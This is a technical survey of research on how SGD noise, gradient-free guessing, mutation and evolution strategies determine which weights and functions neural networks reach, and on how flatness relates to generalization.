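In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues fitted networks without gradients, and therefore without gradient noise. Their "guess and check" method drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. They used LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images.

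Such a network can fit the training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images. But the guessed networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy far more of weight space than those that generalize poorly (the volume hypothesis).

The method works only for very small training sets. A function that assigned two labels at random would fit 16 images with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 images with probability 1 in 4.3 billion. Networks do not assign labels this way, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of images. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 training images. For larger sets they used other gradient-free searches, which start from existing weights and keep changes that help. The networks they found also generalized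 about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such a search does not choose evenly among all the weights that fit.

Earlier gradient-free experiments leave similar gaps. The method in *RSO* (2020) changes one weight at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the loss. It reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST and 81.8% on CIFAR-10, but it measures the loss on small batches, so it removes gradients without removing the randomness of the batches. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones, and all of them generalized far better than a linear model. This is a weak test, since methods that pass it may still differ greatly from one another.

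Chiang and colleagues compared guessed networks with SGD-trained networks only when the two had similar training loss, after normalizing the size of the weights. They say SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most guessed networks have a higher loss. But if SGD tends to find lower-loss networks among those that classify every training image correctly, that tendency is itself an implicit bias, and the comparison removes it.

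Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment with 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. They produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 by guessing. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy and the guessed networks 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, the SGD networks averaged about 96.3%, while the accuracy of the guessed networks did not change.

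The size of the weights affects SGD but not guessing. In this ReLU network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the class with the higher score stays the same. SGD starts with very large scores, so once it classifies the images correctly, the loss and gradients are tiny and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein conclude that the original experiment compared guessing with an SGD run that had effectively ended too early.

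They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images, and SGD almost always improved the test accuracy. Most guessed solutions in this task are therefore worse than those SGD finds, even though they generalize much better than chance.

This is evidence that the optimizer has an effect, but not specifically that noise does. Peleg and Hein used batches of two images and did not report a full-batch comparison. After a network classifies every image correctly, their loss function still decreases as the gap between the two scores widens. Gradient descent without noise also widens this gap, and in linear classifiers it converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the training examples. The difference between 83% and 96% could therefore come mostly from following the gradient.

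### Why most weights that fit might generalize

Random guessing is equally likely to find any weight setting that fits the data, much like a population spread evenly over a neutral network. According to the volume account, most of these settings already generalize. A simple function needs few neurons, and the remaining weights can take many values as long as they do not interfere. A complicated function constrains more weights and so occupies a smaller part of weight space.

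Buzaglo and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2024, and Madhow and Wang (2026) outline and extend it in *Deep lifts*. The theorem assumes that each weight can take only a finite number of values, Q, the labels contain no errors, and a small network can compute the target function exactly. The learner chooses at random among all weight settings for a larger network that fit the training data.

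The first step is to find a lower limit for p, the share of all weight settings that compute the target function. Suppose the large network has D layers of W neurons, and the small one needs w neurons per layer. One can copy the small network into the large one and set to zero every weight through which the extra neurons could affect the copy. This fixes about wW weights per layer and leaves the others free, so p is at least about Q^(−wWD). If W is 1,000 and w is 10, the copy fixes only about 1% of the weights.

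Now consider a weight setting that gives the wrong answer on at least a fraction ε of inputs. It fits n random training examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, settings with such a high error that still fit the data therefore occupy less than this share of weight space. Settings that compute the target function always fit. The probability that a randomly chosen fit has an error of at least ε is then at most

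e^(−εn) / p

For example, if only one weight setting in 2¹⁰⁰ computes the target function, a random setting that fits 740 training examples has an error below 10% with a probability of at least 99%. The number of weights affects the formula only through p, so a network can have far more weights than training examples and still generalize without help from the optimizer.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume, so the counting argument fails. Madhow and Wang let each weight of the copy vary within a small interval and use strongly negative constants to keep the extra neurons switched off. They prove that the error is at most wdWD/n, up to logarithmic and constant factors, where d is the depth of the small network. The additional factor d arises because small changes in the weights can compound from layer to layer.

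The theorem shows that a network's architecture can be enough for generalization. It does not describe training, so SGD could still have a bias that makes generalization better or worse than it would be under random choice.

### Corrupted labels and very wide networks

Madhow and Wang also allow some training labels to be wrong. A network that must fit the wrong labels can still generalize, because it can memorize them with a few extra neurons. If m of the n labels are wrong and the network is W neurons wide, their upper bound on the error rate grows by at least about Wm/n. For a network 1,000 neurons wide with 1% of labels wrong, this term is at least about 10, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful only if the share of wrong labels is well below 1/W.

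Their limit also rises with the width of the network if the number of examples stays the same. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, using a product of weight matrices. They prove that as the width grows, randomly guessed weights that fit the measurements generalize no better than random weights chosen without regard to them.

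For two layers, each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden neuron. With very many neurons, the entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, so the measured entries carry no information about the rest. In the earlier 2 × 2 table with three known entries of 1, for instance, the fourth entry would be a random number unrelated to the other three.

Greater depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so if the true matrix has rank one, a guess that fits the measurements is usually close to the true matrix. In the same table, rank one would force the fourth entry to be 1. The proof assumes linear layers and a normalization that keeps the size of the product fixed.

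Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one with 15 measurements. Guessing became worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent from small starting weights did well throughout for linear and tanh networks. The experiment contradicts the volume hypothesis for wide networks. It does not support noise as the alternative, because the gradient descent had no gradient noise, and its starting weights and path were enough to select the right matrix.

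The theorem about width has limits too. It does not cover ReLU networks, and it holds for a fixed tolerance in fitting the measurements, so a strict enough tolerance might still help at any given width. The task is also equivalent to giving a network inputs that have nothing in common. Images do have things in common, so even a very wide random network tends to give similar images similar outputs, and fitting one image can help with another.

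In image classifiers, by contrast, Peleg and Hein found that greater width improved SGD but had little effect on guessing, and that greater depth made guessing worse. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessing improves with width, but Peleg and Hein found that this trend reverses when the loss is normalized differently. Together with the matrix results, this suggests that neither width nor depth always helps. Depth helped in the matrix task because deep products of random matrices have low rank, as did the target. Whether most weight settings that fit the training data generalize depends on how closely the target resembles the functions that random networks tend to compute.

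### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the volume account on larger training sets. In a typical experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They treated two networks as having the same function if both gave the same label to every example in a test set. Then they estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function.

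Because guessing would have taken too long, they calculated these probabilities with Gaussian processes, statistical models that match random networks of infinite width. The data included images, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and the networks included fully connected, convolutional and recurrent ones. The functions that random weights produce most often were also the ones SGD found most often. Their probabilities under random weights ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and simple functions with few test errors had the highest. Adam and other variants of SGD gave similar results.

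Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of implicit bias and the optimizer a secondary one. However, their comparison spans hundreds of orders of magnitude. If SGD found an accurate function ten times as often as random weights do, the difference would look small on that scale but could still affect test accuracy. Mingard and colleagues did find smaller differences between optimizers. Changing the batch size changed how often Adam found particular functions, and changing the learning rate could compensate. This is consistent with an effect of gradient noise, which depends on both batch size and learning rate.

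Mingard and colleagues may also have reduced the effect of the optimizer by stopping most runs after the first pass with perfect training accuracy. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, and found that networks trained for only one pass had training losses much closer to those of guessed networks. Much of the difference between SGD and random choice may therefore develop after the network has fitted the data. The shorter runs would also leave little time for slow drift along the zero-loss set. Peleg and Hein further object that an approximation based on infinite width does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues chose wide networks to reduce this problem.

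Their method groups together all weight settings that give the same test labels, so it can show whether SGD prefers some functions, but not whether it prefers some weights among those that compute the same function. Even if SGD and random weights agreed perfectly, gradient noise could still determine how the network represents the function.

### Training that uses each example once

The full-batch experiments reused the same images at every step, whereas large language models often train on each example only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared single-pass training with repeated training on a smaller set. They trained ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10, another image classifier on ImageNet, and the 124-million-weight language model GPT-2-small on web text. The ImageNet runs only approximated single-pass training, with ten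 passes over randomly altered images.

When the networks trained repeatedly on the smaller sets, runs with large batches improved faster at first, but runs with small batches eventually reached a lower loss on new data. In single-pass training, larger batches always gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. Small batches were still useful because each step requires less computation.

Gradient noise could in principle have helped in this setting, even though single-pass training has no gap between performance on old and new data for an implicit bias to close. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay could still improve the results.

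The noisier runs might have been following a different path to a worse function, or the same path with added fluctuations. To find out which, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size partway through training. For GPT-2-small, they raised it from 64 to 512 after 60% of the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start. They call this common path the "golden path".

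Two networks can have the same loss but make different predictions, so the researchers also compared outputs. They measured the distance between two networks as half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, averaged over the test data. If one network assigns 90% and 10% to two classes and the other assigns 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.2. On the synthetic images, they raised the batch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. At the same loss, the distance between this network and one trained with large batches throughout soon became almost the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different random starts. The result for GPT-2-small was similar.

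This is good evidence that early gradient noise has little lasting effect on predictions in these settings. It agrees with the solvable models in which fresh data determine the function and noise mainly changes the speed of learning. But the low-noise runs still used batches of 512, not the exact gradient, and a systematic effect smaller than the difference between runs from two random starts could go unnoticed.

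Vyas and colleagues also prove that SGD follows the path of noise-free gradient descent on average if the loss is quadratic in the weights. The gradient is then linear in the weights, so random deviations in opposite directions cancel on average. In the two-weight model they do not cancel, and their average effect balances the weights. The proof therefore does not cover the mechanism by which gradient noise breaks exact symmetries.

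### Different weights behind the same outputs

Accuracy and the distance between outputs cannot be used to distinguish between equivalent weight settings. In the two-weight model, for example, SGD with label noise balances the weights and full-batch descent does not, but both networks give the same outputs. Removing the noise therefore changes the weights but none of the quantities that Vyas and colleagues measure.

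They note that a simple version of the golden path hypothesis fails for the weights themselves, partly because of permutation symmetries and inactive neurons, and they leave a more careful version to later work. Researchers looking for a systematic effect of noise would therefore have to compare quantities that do not depend on the order of the neurons, such as the balance between incoming and outgoing weights.

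The length of training matters for such a comparison because weights can approach balance much more slowly than the loss falls. The GPT-2-small run in which the batch size rose from 64 to 512 lasted about 4,800 steps. Some of its weights may still have been far from a noise equilibrium when it ended, even though its loss had long followed the large-batch curve. A difference in balance could also affect the outputs later if the network continues training on new data.

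## Networks trained by mutation compared with networks trained by gradients

In the simulation with block-based chromosomes, evolution determined a network's connections and gradient-based training set the weights. Mutation and selection can also set the weights, so they can be compared directly with gradient descent on the same network.

### Gradient descent from random mutations

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyse a simple evolutionary procedure. It keeps one network and mutates all the weights at once, adding to each an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². It always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β means stricter selection.

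If the vector of changes ε is small, the loss changes by about ε·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient. Half of all mutations go downhill and survive. The others survive with probability of about 1 − β(ε·∇L). Without any rejections the average step would be zero, because ε and −ε are equally likely, so the average step comes entirely from the rejected uphill mutations. Over all mutations, ε(ε·∇L) averages σ²∇L, and the uphill half contributes half of this. The average step is therefore

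−(βσ²/2) ∇L

The average change is a step of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2. Most small mutations survive, so each weight also receives Gaussian white noise, which has a variance of about σ² and is independent of the changes to other weights. With β = 1,000 and σ = 0.001, the learning rate is 0.0005. Where the slope for a weight is 0.1, the average step is 0.00005, and the random part is typically 20 times as large.

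If selection rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the loss is. Whitelam and colleagues compare this to gradient clipping. Neither case requires a population, since selection can accept or reject mutations to a single network.

They tested the result on networks that learned a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights, the average over 1,000 evolutionary runs from the same starting weights closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. Agreement was closer with smaller mutations. In a test with less strict selection, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but their average resembled it.

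Averaging the weights from different runs can be misleading when many weight settings are equivalent, because two runs can fit the data perfectly while their average does not. In the two-weight model, (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) both have the product 1, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has the product 1.56.

### Why white noise need not choose the same weights

Mutation and SGD agree on the average step, but they may still reach different weights along a degenerate direction. This is an inference from the two theories, which the sine-wave experiments did not test. The noise equilibrium arises because SGD's noise varies along the symmetry, whereas mutation's white noise is equally strong in every direction and at every position.

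In the two-weight model, mutation should therefore let the imbalance drift at random, as injected Gaussian noise did, instead of shrinking it as SGD with label noise does.

The long-run distribution that Whitelam and colleagues derive leads to the same conclusion. In it, the probability of a weight setting is proportional to e^(−βL), so it depends only on the loss L. In the two-weight model with positive u and w, the weights therefore spend as much time at ratios u/w between 1 and 2 as at ratios between 1,000 and 2,000, and the same is true of every other doubling. The range of ratios is infinite, so the weights never settle. Similarly, a very small population on a neutral network visits all equally fit genotypes equally often.

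Training by mutation could also produce different functions from SGD. With strict selection and weights confined to a fixed range, the long-run distribution of networks is close to that of random guessing. Peleg and Hein found that networks obtained by guessing often generalize worse than those trained with SGD.

### An equivalence that keeps the batches

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a model of natural evolution developed by the biologists John Gillespie and Allen Orr. They assume that each organism has one copy of its genes, that selection is strong, and that mutations are rare enough for each to spread or disappear before the next one arrives. The corresponding algorithms test random mutations one at a time and keep those that improve the loss. This excludes recombination and any method that combines several mutations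 into one step.

Their theorem compares an SGD step with the best of N random mutations of limited size, all scored on the same batch. The loss is nearly linear over a small enough distance, so the best possible mutation points directly opposite the batch gradient. As N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero, the best mutation found converges on average to the SGD step. The proof requires a smooth loss and a nonzero gradient.

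Because this procedure scores mutations on a batch, its noise approaches the structure of gradient noise, which white noise lacks, as the number of mutations per batch grows. With enough mutations, evolution should therefore balance the weights in the two-weight model, as SGD does. But real networks would need far too many mutations for this to be practical. With 100 weights, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is below one in 10³⁰. With far fewer mutations than required, the best one is still mostly random, and the noise is closer to white noise.

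Kucharavy and colleagues argue that a small sample can train a large network because many directions lower the loss. In an image classifier with 9,854 weights, SGD updates from different batches of four MNIST images were typically about 80 degrees apart. The researchers then trained this network by testing 20 mutations per round, and it reached 60% accuracy after about 800 rounds. Changing the number of mutations per round only moderately affected the training speed.

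This shows that the method can learn, but not that it matches SGD in practice. Each mutation required a pass through all 60,000 training images. The total was about 960 million image evaluations, while SGD reached about 85% accuracy after processing 120,000 images. Scoring on the full training set also removed batch noise, and the algorithm kept only mutations that lowered the loss, which ruled out neutral drift. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the two processes reach the same weights among equivalent ones.

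The "population" in this experiment is also only the number of mutations tested per round, and these mutants do not form competing lineages. The theory assumes that mutations are rare, so neither it nor the experiment covers the large populations that evolve robustness.

A separate experiment examined the common belief that flat minima generalize better. Kucharavy and colleagues used SGD to train networks on eight of the ten digits, then added the other two. Networks at flatter minima did not learn the new digits faster, but they performed better on corrupted images. The researchers conclude that flatness reflects redundant features and is similar to a robust genotype's tolerance of mutations. However, the flattest networks had also been trained with pixels and hidden activity randomly deleted, which directly trains a network to tolerate missing information.

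They also argue against mixing several successful mutations into one step, because the angles between such mutations looked like those between random directions. But with 9,854 weights, the angles would look random even if mixing helped. A random mutation that lowers the loss typically has a cosine of only about 0.008 with the downhill direction, and two such mutations are almost perpendicular to each other. Averaging 100 of them still raises the cosine to about 0.08, because their small downhill parts add up while the rest largely cancels.

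### Evolution strategies and robustness

Evolution strategies use this kind of averaging. At each step, they create many randomly perturbed copies of a network, score them, and move the weights toward the perturbations that scored well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this optimizes the average score of the perturbed copies, not the score of the network at their centre. In one two-dimensional example, the highest-scoring points formed a ring around a region that scored zero. When the perturbations were large, the search settled with its centre in that region, because most of the perturbed points then lay on the ring.

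For small perturbations of variance σ², the average loss over the cloud is approximately

loss at the centre + (σ²/2) × sharpness

SGD with even label noise effectively adds a term to the loss of the same form as the one evolution strategies add. In the two-weight model with loss ½(uw − 1)², evolution strategies add exactly ½σ²(u² + w²) plus a constant. For a given product uw, this term is smallest when the weights are balanced, so evolution strategies should push toward balanced weights on average, even though their perturbations are white noise. The procedure of Whitelam and colleagues lacks this push because it evaluates each mutation separately. With uneven label noise, evolution strategies and SGD should differ again, because SGD can then select sharp solutions while evolution strategies still penalize sharpness. These are inferences from the formulas, not experimental results.

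Lehman and colleagues tested the robustness of networks with about 167,000 weights that control a simulated walking robot. They trained ten networks with an evolution strategy, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a gradient-based method of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). All reached similar rewards. To measure robustness, they perturbed each network 1,000 times and divided the median reward after perturbation by the original reward. The networks trained with the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than those trained with either of the other methods.

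The test used perturbations of the same size as those in the evolution strategy's training, which favoured that method. Perturbations of a fixed size also matter less in networks with larger weights, which could have contributed to the result. But the genetic algorithm had mutated its networks too, and they were less robust than the gradient-trained ones even when the test used the genetic algorithm's smaller mutations. Exposure to random mutations is therefore not enough to make a network robust. The theory of neutral evolution may not apply here, because it describes populations that have settled among equally fit genotypes, whereas the genetic algorithm's population was evolving toward higher rewards.

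Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, question whether the cloud makes evolution strategies different from finite-difference methods. A finite-difference method estimates a slope by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the score changes. Raisbeck and colleagues prove that, with many weights and many samples, an evolution strategy steps in the same direction as a finite-difference method that uses equally large random perturbations. In high dimensions, almost all these perturbations have nearly the same length, about 8.2 for the walking robot.

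This does not contradict the robustness result, because Lehman and colleagues compared evolution strategies with finite differences that use tiny perturbations. Raisbeck and colleagues state that the shared direction matches the true gradient only if the perturbations are small. With large perturbations, the finite-difference method also averages over a wide region, so it should lead to robust weights too.

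### Language models tuned by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models that have billions of them. Two later studies compared evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common gradient-based method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

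Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tuned models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights on four mathematical and reasoning tasks, using an evolution strategy and GRPO, a gradient-based method. The two methods scored within about four percentage points of each other in seven of eight comparisons, and GRPO led by 22 points in the eighth. On one task, though, the evolution strategy had moved the larger model's weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO after 500 steps. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most of them. Accuracy on an unrelated test fell by about 10% from its peak under the evolution strategy and stayed stable under GRPO.

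Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large movement as a random walk. An evolution strategy tests only a few perturbations per step, so the average of these perturbations contains much random movement. Along directions that do not affect the score, nothing corrects it. If d is the number of weights, N the number of perturbations per step, T the number of steps and α the step size, the expected squared distance from the start is about

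α²Td/N

The main model had about four billion weights, and each step used 30 perturbations and a step size of 0.00075. After 100 steps, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 steps across four tasks, the formula gives 173, which also matches the measurement. GRPO had moved the weights by only 1.0 by the end of the first task and 1.8 by the end of the fourth.

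The two methods changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, but accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the two final models, so no barrier separated them. In the theory of Hoy and colleagues, noiseless gradient descent does not move along flat directions, while an evolution strategy drifts randomly along them. This supports the distinction between white noise and gradient-based updates in a much larger network than the two-weight model.

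Most of these directions were flat only for the task being trained. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Movement along an exact symmetry would have left every score unchanged. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO, so the evolution strategy's wandering did not make the model worse at everything.

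The size of the gap also depends on the settings. According to the formula, using 100 times as many perturbations per step would reduce the random distance tenfold. GRPO is itself noisy because it samples answers, and neither study varied that noise separately. The comparisons show that networks with similar accuracy can have very different weights, but not how gradient noise affects which weights training reaches among those that compute the same function.

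### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with nearly identical outputs. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network generated each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. An evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks and gradually added neurons and connections.

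Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network to standard layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved network's picture. Because the inputs are pixel coordinates, the activity of each hidden neuron can be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network that produces a skull, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and changing certain individual weights opened the mouth or closed an eye. The gradient-trained network produced the same skull from irregular, mostly asymmetric patterns, and changing individual weights distorted it. They call the gradient-trained network's representation a fractured entangled representation.

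The paper describes the training as SGD, but every step used all the pixels, so there was no gradient noise. Noise therefore cannot have caused the irregular patterns, and the experiment does not show whether it would have made them more regular.

The evolved networks differed from the trained ones in other ways besides mutation. People chose the parents without a fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same type of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were much larger than the originals. This suggests that searching without a fixed target mattered more than mutation, although size is only an indirect sign of a disorganized network.

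The trained network still appeared disorganized when the researchers used a standard statistical method to look for regular features spread across several neurons, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. These results address another possible objection, that the network contains regular features in combinations of neurons.

Architecture explains part of the difference. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomized most of its remaining weights and trained it with gradients. Some hidden neurons then developed symmetric patterns. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons from a gradient-trained network and retrained it, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. This made the remaining patterns more regular, while three standard pruning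 methods did not have this effect at the same size. The best number of layers also differed between pictures.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more regular patterns without evolving the network. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden activity of the first, and penalized the first for activity that was hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, gradient descent reproduced a Picbreeder butterfly using visibly more regular patterns. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original comparison, which suggested that open-ended search might be necessary.

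The butterfly result is based on visual inspection, but a second experiment measured generalization. Small transformers learned division modulo 97, a task on which networks often generalize only long after they have fitted the training examples. Adding the penalty to weight decay reduced the median number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new examples by a factor of about 12. This count excludes the training of the second network.

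## Where the loss landscape differs from a genotype–phenotype map

Effective fitness and the entropic loss both describe a noisy process as the optimization of a single quantity, which combines the original fitness or loss with the average effect of the noise. Two genotypes with equal fitness, or two weight settings with equal loss, differ in this quantity if noise favors one over the other.

### What breaks a tie in both cases

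According to Stephens, mutation and recombination preserve the tie between two equally fit genotypes if they change both genotypes' shares of the population by the same amount in every generation. This condition applies to genotypes that start with equal shares. If the shares are unequal, the changes must be proportional to them for the genotypes to have equal effective fitness.

Stephens's simplest case is a flat landscape, in which all genotypes are equally fit and equally common. Each genotype has the same number of other genotypes at every mutational distance, so it gains as many copies through mutation as it loses. All genotypes therefore have the same effective fitness, and mutation does not break the symmetry among them.

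In the three-genotype chain 01–00–10, only the two end genotypes keep equal shares, at 29.3% each in a large population. Their shares are equal because swapping the two sites turns 01 into 10 without changing any fitness value or mutation probability. No such swap turns 00 into 01, and 00 settles at 41.4%.

The symmetry theorems for the entropic loss have the same form. Ziyin and colleagues prove that the entropic loss keeps every orthogonal symmetry. Such symmetries preserve distances between weight settings, just as exchanging two sites preserves the number of mutations between genotypes. Rescaling the weights (1, 1) to (2, 1/2) preserves the original loss but not the distances, and gradient noise favors one of these two settings over the other.

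In both fields, therefore, two options remain tied if some transformation turns one into the other while preserving both the original quantity and the geometry in which the noise acts. Permuted networks meet this criterion, so only chance or the starting weights can determine which one training reaches.

The criterion does not work in reverse, because a difference in surroundings does not always favour one equivalent genotype or weight setting over another. If every genotype on a neutral network has exactly three neutral neighbours, a large population spreads evenly over the network, even if its layout is irregular. Likewise, adding the same constant to all of a classifier's output biases changes the length of the weight vector but not the gradient noise.

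Effective fitness and the entropic loss also differ in what they can predict. Effective fitness is exact only because it is calculated from the change that actually occurred, and it depends on the current make-up of the population. The entropic loss depends on a single weight setting and predicts the next step. Ziyin and colleagues show that the error in this prediction is proportional to the cube of the learning rate.

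### A population and a single trajectory

In a large population, robust genotypes become common because lineages at fragile genotypes lose more offspring. A single walker has no competitors. SGD also moves a single weight setting, so the genetic model predicts that it won't favor robust weights. Yet a single SGD run with label noise balances the weights of the two-weight model, so the bias toward robust weights must come from the SGD steps.

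Even without competitors, a walker can spend more time in some places than others if the amount of noise depends on its position. For example, a walker on a ring of sites might be equally likely to step left or right, but move in 40% of rounds at noisy sites and only 10% at quiet ones. In the long run, it spends four times as long at each quiet site as at each noisy one, because it leaves quiet sites more slowly.

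The single walker on a neutral network also moves rarely from a fragile genotype, since most mutants there are lethal. But in the long run it does not spend more time there than at other genotypes, because it steps between any two neighbours at the same rate in both directions. On the ring, the rate depends on the site the walker is leaving. SGD is like the ring in this respect, because it computes each batch gradient at the current weights before taking the step.

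Ziyin and colleagues use a similar intuition to explain why noise draws weights toward symmetric states, such as two identical neurons. They compare noise strength to temperature and describe symmetric states as "colder" because the noise there acts in fewer directions. They say this argument still lacks a formal treatment.

The intuition correctly predicts the direction in which the two-weight model moves, but not the mechanism. The walker on the ring reaches quiet sites by taking random steps along the ring. In the two-weight model, SGD noise never pushes the weights along the hyperbola of equivalent settings, and the imbalance between the weights shrinks only because the steps have finite size.

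The closest genetic counterpart is a difference in mutation rates. In the earlier example with three genotypes, A and C were equally fit, but A mutated ten times as often. If both rates were low enough for the population to behave like a single walker, it would leave A ten times as quickly as C and spend about 91% of its time at C, even if no mutants were lethal.

Running SGD many times in parallel would introduce competition only if one discarded the worse runs and continued with copies of the better ones. Even then, robust weights would gain an advantage only if random changes damaged some of the copies before the runs were compared.

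### Distance in weight space

Mutational robustness depends on which mutations are likely. If changes between chemically similar letters (A and G, or C and U) are each twice as likely as other changes, the robustness of the codon CUG rises from 4/9 to 1/2, and that of UUA from 2/9 to 1/3. But biochemistry determines these probabilities, so writing the sequence in a different notation does not change them.

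In a neural network, notation matters. Suppose a programmer stores half of u in the two-weight model and doubles it whenever the network uses it. The network can compute the same functions as before. However, the slope with respect to the stored number is twice as large, and each change to that number counts double, so the same learning rate now moves u four times as far. The step calculation then gives

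new (u²/4 − w²) = (1 − 4η²g²) × old (u²/4 − w²)

where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the batch loss with respect to the product uw. With persistent label noise, SGD now approaches u = 2w, or about (1.41, 0.71) when the product is 1, instead of (1, 1).

Giving u four times the learning rate of w has the same effect. Ziyin and colleagues account for this with a more general entropic loss that scales each squared gradient component in proportion to its weight's learning rate. Which of the equivalent weights the noise leads to therefore depends partly on the optimizer and the notation.

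In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argue against the idea that flat minima explain generalization, because rescaling weights can change sharpness without changing the function. For the loss ½(uw − 1)², the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 1/10), although the function is the same at both points. They prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with nonzero curvature has arbitrarily sharp equivalents. In deeper networks, rescaling whole layers can make the loss curve sharply in many directions at once.

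Another definition of flatness measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a small margin. In the two-weight model, this region includes the strip between the curves uw = 1 − δ and uw = 1 + δ for some small δ. The part of the strip between u = 1 and u = 2 has an area of about 1.39δ, and so does the part for each further doubling of u, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where neither layer is zero, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure.

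A third definition uses the largest increase in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink one layer's weights until the point where they are all zero lies within that distance. At that point the network ignores its input, so its loss is usually high. Dinh and colleagues could not find the same problem when the search for the largest increase covered only a random subset of directions.

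They also consider changes of coordinates that are not symmetries. Suppose a loss has equally sharp minima at θ = 1 and θ = 4, and we replace θ with s². This multiplies the second derivative at each minimum by 4s², which is 4 at the first and 16 at the second. The second minimum is now four times as sharp as the first, but the functions at both minima and their errors on new data are unchanged.

The argument shows that sharp equivalent networks exist, without showing that training reaches them. If persistent noise always leads to the same point along a symmetry, sharpness has a definite value there and could still correlate with generalization. But low sharpness cannot by itself cause good generalization, because rescaling a trained network can make it very sharp without changing any of its outputs.

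### Flatness after removing the symmetries

One way to make a measure of flatness depend only on the function is to take its lowest value over all equivalent weights. In the two-weight model, the lowest sharpness for a product p is 2|p|. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) applies this method to a classifier's final layer, where adding the same numbers to the weights of every class leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

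Another repair changes the measure of distance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. The resulting sharpness is the same for all weights that compute the same function, unlike the ordinary sum of second derivatives.

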